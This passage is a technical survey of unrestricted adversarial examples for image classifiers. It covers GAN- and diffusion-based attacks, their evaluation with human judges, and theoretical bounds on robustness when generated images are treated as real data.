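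The first targets were two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang and the other by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong. Both were certified against changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted attack images per digit against each classifier. The workers assigned 86.6 percent of the images to the intended digit for the Raghunathan classifier and 88.8 percent for the Kolter and Wong classifier. Song and colleagues report these figures as success rates, alongside the certified maximum success rates for any perturbation attack within the 0.1 limit, which were 35.0 and 5.8 percent.

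The 88.8 percent and the 5.8 percent are shares of different sets of images. Kolter and Wong's classifier had a certificate for 94.2 percent of the MNIST test digits, so an attacker who must start from a test digit and stay within the budget can succeed on at most the other 5.8 percent. The search returns only images that the classifier misclassifies, and 88.8 percent is the share of those images that people accept as the intended digit.

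The success rate is a poor measure of how hard a classifier is to fool. Suppose the search fools one classifier from every starting code and another from only one code in a thousand. If people accept the same share of the resulting images, the attack has the same success rate against both classifiers, though it takes about a thousand times as many searches against the second. The success rate also depends heavily on the generator. In the attack on Kolter and Wong's classifier, workers accepted 96.3 percent of the images meant as an 8 but only 57.3 percent of those meant as a 1.

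About 8,900 of the 10,000 images were digits that people could read but a certified classifier got wrong. If the classifier had been right about every readable digit, the search would have returned only the generator's failures, and the success rate would have been near zero. The certificate remained valid because it didn't cover these images.

Song and colleagues then attacked three adversarially trained networks, this time aiming for a specific wrong label. They generated 100 images for each pair of source and target classes.

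| Network | Accuracy on real images | PGD success rate | Success rate of generated images | Success rate with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network by Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD figures show how well the networks resisted small perturbations. Song and colleagues point out that they are not directly comparable with the last two columns, because the PGD attacks counted any wrong label as a success and had a limited budget. The PGD figures also give the share of test images that the attack broke, while the other columns give the share of misclassified images that people accepted. The SVHN network was a weak test anyway, since PGD already broke 59.9 percent of its test images.

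### Whether people notice, and whether other classifiers fail

A perturbation attack can also defeat a certified classifier if its budget is large enough. Song and colleagues raised the PGD budget to 0.31 against the classifier by Raghunathan and colleagues and to 0.2 against Kolter and Wong's, and the attacks succeeded 86.0 and 83.5 percent of the time. They then showed workers an attack image next to a real one and asked which was synthetic, a test in which guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

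Workers found the generated images harder to spot than the PGD images, but still recognised them about three times in four. For attacks on the classifier by Raghunathan and colleagues, they picked out the PGD images 92.9 percent of the time and the generated ones 76.8 percent of the time. For attacks on Kolter and Wong's classifier, the figures were 87.6 and 78.2 percent. How much this matters depends on the attack. A spammer does not care whether a picture looks synthetic, and a person looking at a fake road sign usually has no real one to compare it with.

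A reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, doubted that the comparison showed much. The reviewer thought the PGD images looked like ordinary digits on a fuzzy background. The fuzz is easy to detect on MNIST, where the background is plain, but might be much harder to see in a photograph. The reviewer also thought the generated digits looked distorted.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the images fool classifiers that the attacker did not have access to. They took the valid images from the attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network and gave them to five other classifiers. Without added noise, the three uncertified classifiers still labeled 92.7 to 95.1 percent of the images correctly, including one with the same architecture as the attacked network but ordinary training. The two certified classifiers labeled 77.1 and 84.3 percent correctly.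 With noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy across the five ranged from 63.0 to 84.9 percent.

Most of the purely generated images therefore exploited weaknesses of one particular network and were not hard to classify in general. An attacker without access to the target network would have had modest success with them.

### The reviewers' objection

Another of the three reviewers called the results against the certified and adversarially trained classifiers "somewhat misleading", because those classifiers were designed for a different threat model. The reviewer asked the paper to state more clearly that this was not a fair evaluation of those defences, and suggested adversarial training on the generated images as the more natural defence to test. The reviewer also noted that all the datasets were small and simple, so it was unclear whether the method would work on ImageNet.

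Song and colleagues concede in the published paper that their 88.8 percent result does not mean the original defence is broken, since they consider a different threat model. The reviewer was right about the defences, but the objection does not weaken the case for letting the attacker supply any input. Kolter and Wong guaranteed that small changes to certain digits would not alter the classifier's answer, and that guarantee holds. But someone using the classifier to read cheques wants correct answers on any legible digit, and an attacker has no reason to use only inputs that the guarantee covers.

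The reviewers disagreed about how new the idea was. One saw no inherent reason why an adversarial example should start from an existing sample, and found the new definition more reasonable. Another pointed to earlier work, including a GAN that generated domain names to get past a detector of malicious domains. Song and colleagues replied in the paper that domain names must satisfy fewer constraints than images and are arguably easier to generate.

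### Training the generator to attack

A year later, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, tested the defence the reviewer had suggested and moved on to ImageNet. They changed the generator itself instead of searching its codes. They took an ordinary trained GAN and trained it further to produce images that the discriminator would still classify as real but the target classifier would misclassify.

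Fooling the classifier and producing realistic inputs are conflicting aims. When Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN for both from the beginning, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, so a step towards fooling the classifier was a step away from realism. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict. They also applied a function s to each loss before multiplying the results, with s(l) = 1 + exp(l) if l is at most 0 and s(l) = 2 + l otherwise.

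For an untargeted attack, l is the classifier's score for the intended class minus its highest score for any other class. An image that the classifier gets right by a margin of 3 has s = 5. If the classifier gets it wrong by the same margin, s is about 1.05, and a larger mistake would hardly lower s further. The generator then gains more by making its images more realistic. Only a fraction of the training steps used the combined loss, and the rest trained the GAN in the ordinary way.

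When Dunn and colleagues attacked Kolter and Wong's classifier, workers assigned 80 percent of the misclassified images to the intended digit, compared with 88.8 percent for Song and colleagues' earlier attack. In side-by-side comparisons, workers mistook the generated image for the real one 24 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent for the earlier attack. The generated images were far from any training digit. Dunn and colleagues picked ten that looked similar to the training set, and the nearest training images still differed by 0.838 in at least one pixel, more than eight times the certified perturbation budget.

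They also repeated the experiment with a GAN that they had not trained to attack anything, and collected the images that the classifier got wrong. Workers accepted 66 percent of these, which is within 14 points of the full method, although this GAN produced misclassified images much more rarely. This supports the view that the success rate largely measures the quality of the generator.

The most important result is that adversarial training did not stop Dunn and colleagues' attack. When they trained a classifier on the outputs of Song and colleagues' attack, it quickly learned to resist them, because that attack can only search the images of one fixed generator. Their own attack adapts by retraining its generator. In each round, they reset the GAN, trained it against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data and trained the classifier until it classified almost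 all of them correctly. After 30 rounds, a newly trained GAN could still fool the classifier with more than 80 percent of its images.

An evaluator who tests a model against only one generator can mistake the model's familiarity with that generator for robustness. This is a serious weakness compared with the norm ball, where every attack at least has the same set of permitted inputs.

On ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues started from BigGAN, one of the best image generators of the time. After 40 training steps, the classifier got more than 99 percent of the generated images wrong. Targeted attacks were harder. It typically took about 100 steps before the classifier gave more than 10 percent of the images the target label, and a standard automatic score of image quality fell from 70 to 12. Workers had judged only the digits, so the 99 percent may include ImageNet pictures that no longer showed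 the right object.

*AT-GAN* also trains a generator to attack. It copies a trained GAN and adjusts the copy so that the target classifier mislabels its images. The training penalizes differences between the copy's image for a given code and the original GAN's image for the same code. The paper calls the results "non-constrained" on the grounds that any random code produces an attack image, whereas Song and colleagues must search near a starting code.

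Dunn and colleagues object that the penalty prevents the generator from producing truly unrestricted examples but does not guarantee that an image stays within a fixed distance of a realistic one. The attack effectively perturbs a generated image instead of a photograph.

On MNIST, four networks trained with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues misclassified between 90.0 and 99.7 percent of the images from *AT-GAN*, compared with between 5.9 and 81.1 percent under PGD. Generation took 0.2 seconds, while the search by Song and colleagues took two and a half minutes. But Dunn and colleagues point out that *AT-GAN* assumes that every image keeps its intended label. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes comparing such attacks fairly as challenging. For example, a 95 percent success rate without human checks of the labels could be better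 or worse than an 80 percent rate with them.

### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in newer attacks. They produce better images, and an attacker can intervene at every denoising step. AdvDiff, an attack from 2024, has a diffusion model generate an image of one class, such as a shark, and at each step uses the target classifier's gradient to adjust the unfinished image so that the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong class.

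Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue in *NatADiff* that guiding a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient often produces an ordinary perturbation attack on a generated image. They generated images with and without the classifier's influence and found only minimal differences. Their explanation is that the diffusion model keeps the image close to natural images, while the gradient moves it towards the nearest region with the wrong label. For a classifier without adversarial training, that region is usually an imperceptible distance away.

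Collins and colleagues designed their attack to produce images that resemble a classifier's natural errors, which are unmodified photographs it gets wrong. These errors often come from misleading context. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may misclassify a shark lying on sand.

- It computes the classifier's gradient over several altered copies of the image, using changes such as crops, rotations and shifts. A tiny perturbation that works on one copy usually fails on the others, so the averaged gradient favours larger, visible features.
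- It asks the diffusion model for an image that combines the true class and the wrong class, and mixes this request with the one for the true class alone. The image then tends to contain features of the wrong class.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report an independent comparison in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. They generated *NatADiff* images against one classifier and tested them on others. Accuracy averaged 34.3 percent across eleven ImageNet classifiers, compared with 89.4 percent on real photographs. Four adversarially trained models had about the same accuracy, 34.5 percent.

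The generated images had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 66.1, compared with 57.8 for real photographs measured against the same reference set. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means they are more alike. However, the accuracy figures treat the requested class as the correct one. If an image has features of two classes and people also think it looks more like the class that wasn't requested, it still counts as the classifier's mistake.

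In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a written instruction such as "realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". Another problem with step-by-step attacks is that the image is mostly noise early in the process, so a classifier's gradient may be of little use for the finished picture. At each step, their method therefore previews the final image using at most four coarse denoising steps, computes the gradient from that preview, and then takes one actual denoising step.

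One test of a generative attack used six images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured the accuracy of six classifiers, three of which also guided the attack. Average accuracy fell to between 9.1 and 15.1 percent, depending on which classifier was the guide. With ResNet-50 as the guide, it was 15.1 percent, compared with 34.5 percent under the best competing generative attack and 87.3 percent under AdvDiff.

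Some of these mistakes are trivial, such as confusing two species of shark. Hu and colleagues therefore ran another test that counted a prediction as wrong only if it missed the broader category, and accuracy was between 28.6 and 35.2 percent.

Their main experiments used a second image, generated from the same instruction without the attack, instead of relying on human judges. The attack counts as a success only if the classifier gets the second image right and the attacked one wrong. The method keeps the two images similar by limiting the distance between them during generation.

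This is a sensible way to avoid counting the generator's own failures, but it reintroduces much of the norm-ball setup that the attack was meant to avoid. The companion image acts as a starting point, and its label carries over to a nearby image. The attacker can choose the starting point, unlike with a perturbed test photograph, but most of the image is no longer part of the attack.

Hu and colleagues also produced three-dimensional objects, and report an attack success rate of 92.2 percent when a classifier viewed them from different angles. But the classifier had little accuracy to lose, since it recognised only 21.5 percent of the objects generated without an attack, compared with 2.8 percent under attack.

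### How "unrestricted" came to include edited images

Song and colleagues used the word "unrestricted" for attacks in which there is no original image and only the class is fixed. Many later papers use it more narrowly, for attacks that start from a given image and may change it without any geometric limit, as long as it still shows the same thing. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) distinguishes the two senses.

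Diffusion models are well suited to editing. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey that includes eighteen diffusion attacks on image classifiers, describes the usual technique, DDIM inversion. The attacker runs the deterministic version of the diffusion process backwards to find a photograph's latent code, changes the code slightly, and turns it back into an image. The result can differ from the photograph in colour, texture or shape by more than any small pixel budget would allow, but it is still a version of that photograph.

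Most of the newest attacks start from a real image. In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) call their method an unrestricted attack, but it changes the coarse structure of a clean image's code and is designed to keep the change invisible. The attack by Chen and colleagues partly inverts a photograph, then adjusts the code at each of the last five denoising steps, guided by the target classifier's reported probabilities. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it lowered average accuracy across the eleven classifiers from 89.4 to 12.1 percent, with an FID of 59.6. It used up to 720 queries per image. The best earlier attack in their comparison left accuracy at 17.7 percent, with an FID of 72.0.

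Each of these adjustments had to stay within an ℓ∞ ball of size 0.1 around the current code, so even this "unrestricted" attack has a norm bound, though not in pixel space. Chen and colleagues compared it with several earlier attacks and identified *NatADiff* as the one that creates its images instead of altering a photograph.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such attacks on people, turned the narrower sense into a formal definition. The attacker must start from an image x that the classifier labels correctly, and produce x′ by a transformation that no pixel norm limits. The example counts if it meets three conditions:

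- people give x′ the same label as x,
- the classifier gives x′ a different label, and
- people's average rating of how modified the image looks differs by at most a tolerance Δ between x′ and x.

Fazlija and colleagues' definition of unrestricted adversarial examples requires a reference image. It largely follows the informal descriptions that they found in earlier benchmarks and contests, including a 2018 contest on such examples. They say that, for simplicity, it leaves out attacks like that of Song and colleagues, whose images were the first to be called unrestricted adversarial examples.

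Gilmer and colleagues objected that the usual threat model requires the attacker to start from an assigned image and make a change that nobody notices. An editing attack drops the pixel norm, but it still starts from an assigned image, and the change must usually still go unnoticed. It is therefore a better model of the pay-per-view pirate, who must keep a particular video recognisable, than of the spammer or the maker of a new stop sign. Even the pirate does not need the change to go unnoticed.

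Editing attacks often fail to produce images that people accept as unmodified. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate real images and images attacked with six methods, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. The attacks were not confined to a norm ball, but with the tolerance Δ set at 0.2, none of the six methods produced images that passed as unmodified.

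## The case for treating a converged generator's outputs as real data

A generated image has no original to compare it with, so the argument for counting it as real data is based on the distribution it is drawn from. Developers can learn about future photographs from a held-out test photograph because it is a random draw from the data distribution. If a generator's outputs follow exactly the same distribution, a random output is also such a draw, and no statistical test could distinguish a batch of outputs from a batch of new photographs. A classifier receives only pixel values, so whether a camera produced them does not affect its output.

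The match has to cover labels as well as images. For every class, such as stop signs, the generator's outputs must follow the same distribution as real photographs of that class. The label given to the generator is then as reliable as the labels in the dataset, and a misclassified output is an ordinary test error. A classifier that gets 2 percent of new photographs wrong will also get 2 percent of random outputs wrong, so an attacker who submits random outputs without any search will need 50 attempts on average to succeed.

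An attacker who searches the codes, as Song and colleagues did, no longer submits random draws, so the share of errors among the submitted images doesn't measure the test error. But the distribution could still have produced each image, so the search is like Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack with an unlimited test set. The covariate shift that Song and colleagues describe then comes entirely from the attacker's choice of codes. This argument holds only for codes that random sampling could plausibly produce, because an extreme code can give an image that practically never occurs in the real data.

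*Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests generators in a way that relies on the same premise, that data from a matching generator can replace real data. Classifiers trained only on generated CIFAR-10 images correctly classified between 89.2 and 91.6 percent of real test images, compared with 92.5 percent after training on real images.

### What the ideal GAN result proves

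The best-known reason to expect a match is the theory of GANs. Let p_data(x) be the probability density of image x in the real data and p_g(x) its density among the generator's outputs. In these terms, the objective that the discriminator D maximises and the generator G minimises is

V(D, G) = ∫ [ p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x)) ] dx.

Goodfellow and colleagues first found the best discriminator for a fixed generator. An ideal discriminator can choose D(x) separately for each image, so it only has to maximise a·log D + b·log(1 − D), where a is p_data(x) and b is p_g(x). The derivative, a/D − b/(1 − D), is zero when D = a/(a + b). The best discriminator is therefore

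D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If an image is three times as likely in the real data as among the outputs, D* is 0.75. Putting D* back into V leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The lowest value of C is therefore −log 4, about −1.386, and a generator reaches it only if p_g equals p_data. The best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image.

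Suppose the real data is half cats and half dogs, and a generator makes flawless pictures of both, but 80 percent of its pictures are cats. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.38 for a cat and 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 for a dog, and C is about −1.285. The generator can still improve by making a larger share of dog pictures, until the shares are equal and C reaches −1.386.

The result describes the optimum but does not show that training reaches it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training would reach it if the discriminator became optimal at every step and each update improved the distribution p_g directly. Their proof relies on C being a convex function of p_g, which rules out false minima. Actual training adjusts the parameters of two neural networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, acknowledges that results depending on convexity do not apply in that setting.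 The proof also assumes access to p_data itself, but developers have only a finite training set, which a generator might memorise.

### Letters with a known generating process

Building a dataset with a known generating process avoids the question of whether a generator has converged. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built such a dataset, called FONTS, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces to produce images of 28 by 28 pixels. The letter, the typeface and six numbers describing the transformation completely determine each image. The program that draws the letters is a generator that matches the data distribution by construction.

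The images that such a process can produce form the data manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image on this surface. Stutz and colleagues also require that the true label remain the most probable one for the changed image, because a classifier should change its prediction if a 5 has been altered into something that is more likely a 6.

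They had to approximate the manifold for three datasets of real images: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA. They did this by training a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN combines an encoder, which turns an image into a latent code, a decoder, which turns a code back into an image, and a discriminator like a GAN's. Since each decoder learned only one class, its outputs should belong to that class.

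Their attack starts from a test image x with label y and looks up its code z, or computes it with the encoder. It then searches for a change ζ to the code that maximises the classifier's loss on the decoded image:

max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), where no number in ζ exceeds 0.3 in size.

The search works like PGD, except that the limit applies to the code and the pixels can change by any amount the decoder allows. For comparison, Stutz and colleagues ran an ordinary perturbation attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured how often each attack made the classifier mislabel images it had originally labelled correctly.

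Perturbations looked like random noise, while changes to the code removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues also searched for the point on the manifold closest to each perturbed image. That point was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Their explanation is that a well-trained classifier's loss is close to zero all along the manifold near a test image. Moving along the manifold therefore hardly changes the loss, so the loss gradient has to point away from the manifold.

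The main experiment varied the number of training images between 250 and 40,000, with five networks for each size. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where Stutz and colleagues think the VAE-GAN images were not close enough to the classifier's real mistakes. The success rate of ordinary perturbations barely changed with test error, except in adversarially trained networks. Results were broadly similar for other attacks and network designs.

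Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new data correctly. Part of this is true by definition, since a misclassified image that the data distribution could produce is a test error. The experiment also shows that more training data reduces both the average error and the errors an attacker can find near a given test image. This was not guaranteed, because a classifier with few errors overall might still have one close to every test image.

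They also trained networks on the attacked codes, which lowered test error considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, as the manifold became harder to approximate. This fits the view that a generator's outputs can stand in for real data to the extent that the generator is accurate. But the evidence for an exact match comes only from FONTS, which has a hand-coded generator. All the attacks started from the code of a test image, so they do not show what happens when an attacker searches from random codes.

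### A limit on every classifier

If a generator's outputs count as the data, mathematicians can prove results that they cannot prove for photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that every image is the output g(z) of a generator g, where the code z consists of d independent random numbers from a normal distribution. They also assumed that g is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving a code by a distance r moves the image by at most L·r, for some constant L.

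The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If a region of code space contains a share Φ(a) of all random codes, then the region and everything within distance r of it contain at least a share Φ(a + r).

Suppose a classifier divides the codes into two equal classes, A and B, by any boundary. Class A has a share of one half, or Φ(0), so class A and everything within distance 2 of it must make up at least Φ(2), or 97.7 percent, of the codes. At least 47.7 percent of all codes are therefore in class B but within 2 of class A. The same is true with the classes swapped, so at least 95.4 percent of codes are within 2 of a code in the other class. For the images generated from these codes, a change of at most 2L is enough to change the classifier's answer.

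With more classes, the paper's formula guarantees that at least 83 percent of images are within 2L of an image the classifier labels differently, as long as no class makes up more than half the data. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. A random code has a length of about √d, and Fawzi and colleagues scale the images to the same typical length. If L is 1, a change of 2 is a fifth of an image's length when d is 100 and a fiftieth when d is 10,000.

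They then estimated L for GANs trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10, with d = 100, and calculated the size of change guaranteed to alter a classifier's label for at least a quarter of the images. On SVHN, this limit was 36 percent of an image's typical length. Real classifiers were far more fragile. Changes of 3.1 to 3.3 percent were enough if the changed image had to be another output of the generator, and 0.4 to 1.4 percent if it could be any image. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 10 percent, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 percent for changes within the generator's outputs and 0.02 to 0.2 percent for arbitrary changes. The limit therefore explains little of the observed fragility.

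Fawzi and colleagues also connected robustness to arbitrary changes with robustness to changes that stay within the generator's outputs. Any classifier can be rebuilt to replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce before classifying it. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x to x′, and the nearest generated image to x′ is x*. Because x is itself a generated image, x* is at least as close to x′ as x is, so the distance from x to x* is at most twice the distance from x to x′. To change the rebuilt classifier's answer, an attacker must therefore make a change at least half as large as the smallest one that would work if the altered image also had to be a generator output. The nearest generated image is difficult to find, however, and the result matters only if the generator is good enough.

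A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* doubted that outputs of this kind of generator come from the real distribution. If two codes produce the faces of two real people, a code halfway between them is also likely, and it produces a face that could be either person. A tiny change then moves the face across an imaginary boundary between the two people. The reviewer thought the paper's limit on robustness reflected such ambiguous images and had little to do with the weaknesses of neural networks on real data.

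Fawzi and colleagues draw a related conclusion. If people withstand small perturbations, then a smooth generator with a very long code cannot accurately model natural images, because the limit on robustness applies to human vision too. They suggest using a different generating function for each class, which removes the smooth path of codes from one class to another.

### How robust a classifier could be

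*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) took up that idea. It defines intrinsic robustness as the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with a test error of at least α could reach on a given distribution. The minimum error is necessary because a perfect classifier would have no errors for an attacker to find.

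Suppose that a share α of each class's codes produce errors. By the isoperimetric inequality, the codes within ε/L of an error make up at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L) of the total, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since the generator moves an image at most L times as far as its code, all those images are within ε of an error. Robust accuracy is then at most

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L),

plus a small allowance for codes where the generator is less smooth than assumed. With a test error of 5 percent and ε = L, this is 1 − Φ(−1.64 + 1), or about 74 percent. An attacker who can only reach one error in 20 by chance can reach one image in four with a change of size L.

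Zhang and colleagues estimated L by sampling 1,000 codes and measuring how fast the image changed in 2,000 directions around each. L was between 7.8 and 10.3 for the digits 0 to 4 in an MNIST generator with a separate function for each class, and 27 in one without class labels. They then generated two datasets, each with a training and a test set, and trained robust classifiers on them. One dataset contained digits and the other contained ten ImageNet classes at 32 by 32 pixels. The budgets below are Euclidean distances.

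| Generated data | Budget | Best measured robust accuracy | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| Digits | 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| Digits | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The gap at larger budgets might mean that better classifiers are possible or that the limit is too high. To find out, Zhang and colleagues measured the same classifiers' robustness to attacks confined to the generator's outputs. A hypothetical second classifier could make the same mistakes as the first on generated images and classify every other image correctly. It would have the same test error, but an attacker would gain nothing by using images the generator cannot produce. Its robust accuracy would therefore equal the first classifier's robust accuracy against the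 confined attack, so the true limit cannot be lower than that.

The confined attack broke far fewer images, especially on the ImageNet classes, where the results came much closer to the theoretical limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robust classifiers were still far from what is possible on real images. The confined attack is hard to run well, though, because the attacker must adjust the code while keeping the image within the pixel budget. If the attack missed adversarial examples, the true limit could be lower than these results suggest.

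Drawing conclusions about real images also requires the generators' outputs to match them. All the images in this experiment, including the training data, came from a GAN. If the GAN left out unusual dogs or ships, its images might be easier to classify robustly than photographs.

### Why a close match may be enough

Classifiers can still tell generated images from real ones, which they could not do if the generator were an ideal GAN. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, trained a network to distinguish real CIFAR-10 images from the outputs of seven generators. It was right 98.3 percent of the time for a diffusion model and at least 99.6 percent for the other six. Its accuracy would have been 50 percent if the generated images had perfectly matched the real distribution. More recent models also leave recognisable traces. In *Probing Visual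 Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a four-way classifier scored 100 percent on unaltered generated images.

However, a network can tell two sets of images apart by differences too small to change what the images show. Sehwag and colleagues proved that robustness on generated and real data must be similar if the two sets are close in distance, even if a discriminator can separate them perfectly.

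For a classifier h and an image x with label y, let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that h does not label y. If h already gets x wrong, r(x) is zero. Now take a real image x and a generated image x″ with the same label. One way to reach an error from x is to go to x″ first and then to the error nearest to x″. The direct route cannot be longer, so

r(x) ≤ distance(x, x″) + r(x″).

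The same holds with x and x″ exchanged, so the two images' distances to their nearest errors differ by no more than the distance between the images.

Suppose we pair all the real images of each class with generated images of that class. The average of r on real data can differ from its average on generated data by at most the average distance within pairs. This holds for any pairing, including the one with the shortest average distance. That shortest average is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Sehwag and colleagues calculate it for each class and average over the classes, assuming that each class makes up the same share of both datasets.

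Suppose there are two equally common classes, cats and dogs. The best pairing puts real and generated cats 0.2 apart on average and real and generated dogs 0.4 apart, so the class-conditional distance is 0.3. If a classifier's average distance to the nearest error is 1.0 on generated images, it is between 0.7 and 1.3 on real ones. If the class-conditional distance were 1.5 instead, the lower end would be zero, so the result would not guarantee any robustness on real images.

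No general bound based on this distance can be tighter. Sehwag and colleagues showed this by moving every real image part of the way towards the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. If the images move by 0.3 on average, the classifier's average robustness falls by exactly 0.3. They also tested the bound on artificial data with ten classes, where they could calculate the distance between distributions, and the measured differences in robustness stayed below the bound.

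The bound applies to average distances, not to robust accuracy, which can change abruptly. If every generated image is 0.51 from the nearest error and every real image is 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02. But with a perturbation budget of 0.5, robust accuracy is 100 percent on the generated images and zero on the real ones.

The same pairing still gives a weaker guarantee about accuracy. If a classifier classifies a generated image correctly under every change of up to 0.5, it also classifies the paired real image correctly when the two are no more than 0.5 apart. With an average pair distance of 0.1, at most a fifth of the pairs can be more than 0.5 apart, so accuracy on real images is at most 20 points below robust accuracy on generated ones. A classifier with no robustness has no such guarantee, because even a tiny difference between the paired images may change its answer.

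Nobody knows the class-conditional distance for real image datasets, and it is hard to estimate from samples because even two sets of photographs from the same source contain few close pairs. Sehwag and colleagues instead used a substitute called ARC. They trained discriminators on images that an attacker could perturb, and measured how quickly accuracy fell towards 50 percent as the allowed perturbation grew. For the diffusion model, even very small perturbations made the real and generated images almost impossible to separate, and ARC was 0.06. For the other generators, ARC was between 0.32 and 1.55. The order of all seven generators by ARC matched their order by how useful their images were for training robust classifiers.

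This is encouraging for diffusion models, but it does not prove that their images are close enough. Sehwag and colleagues proved that the class-conditional distance is at least four times ARC, so a high ARC rules out a close match. Because this is only a lower bound, the distance could still be large when ARC is low.

### Tests made of generated images

Some researchers already use generated images as test data. *GenSyn10* (2026) is a dataset of 60,000 images in the format of CIFAR-10, with 20,000 from each of three generators. Classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 labeled up to 96.86 percent of them correctly without further training. Most of the images must therefore match the labels the generators were asked to depict, and any differences from photographs did little to reduce the best classifier's accuracy.

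Other test sets are difficult on purpose. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to combine 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, recognised the object in about 94 to 96 percent of these images, compared with 74.6 percent of ImageNet photographs, so unusual backgrounds alone did not make the generated images hard.

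The images were difficult because of how they were selected. Zhang and colleagues kept only images that four chosen models all got wrong, then had people remove the generator's failures. ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier, scored 12.6 percent on the remaining 4,835 images, compared with 67.7 percent on ImageNet. A version of CLIP that was not used in the selection fell from 68.0 to 21.9 percent.

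A low score on *ImageNet-D* therefore does not mean that a model would do badly on generated images in general, or on photographs. As a check, Zhang and colleagues selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way. That version of CLIP scored 11.1 percent on the hard photographs. LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, two models that answer questions about pictures, scored 41.4 and 65.2 percent on the hard photographs, and 49.7 and 72.0 percent on the hard generated images. Mistakes on generated images carried over to new models almost as much as mistakes on photographs did.

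Generated tests might still rank models correctly even if the scores are too low or too high. Zhang and colleagues plotted 25 models and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better on *ImageNet-D*. But LLaVa, MiniGPT-4 and similar models had an easier task, since their prompt offered only the right answer and one wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent, about what LLaVa achieved.

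Without these models, the evidence is much weaker. The paper lists individual scores for ten other classifiers, three of them versions of CLIP. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and on *ImageNet-D* is about −0.3 across all ten, and about 0.4 across the seven that are not versions of CLIP. Accuracy on *ImageNet-D* correlates more strongly, at about 0.9 across the ten, with accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects with controlled backgrounds. Much of that correlation comes from CLIP doing better on both, and ten models is a small sample. Even so, these scores suggest that *ImageNet-D* predicts accuracy on photographs of objects in unfamiliar settings better than it predicts accuracy on ordinary photographs.

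The evidence is better for images that simple algorithms have degraded, for example with noise or blur. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared accuracy on such images with accuracy on photographs taken in bad conditions, and found correlations between 0.69 and 0.86. But the degraded images start from real photographs, so the result does not show that images made from scratch would predict real-world accuracy equally well.

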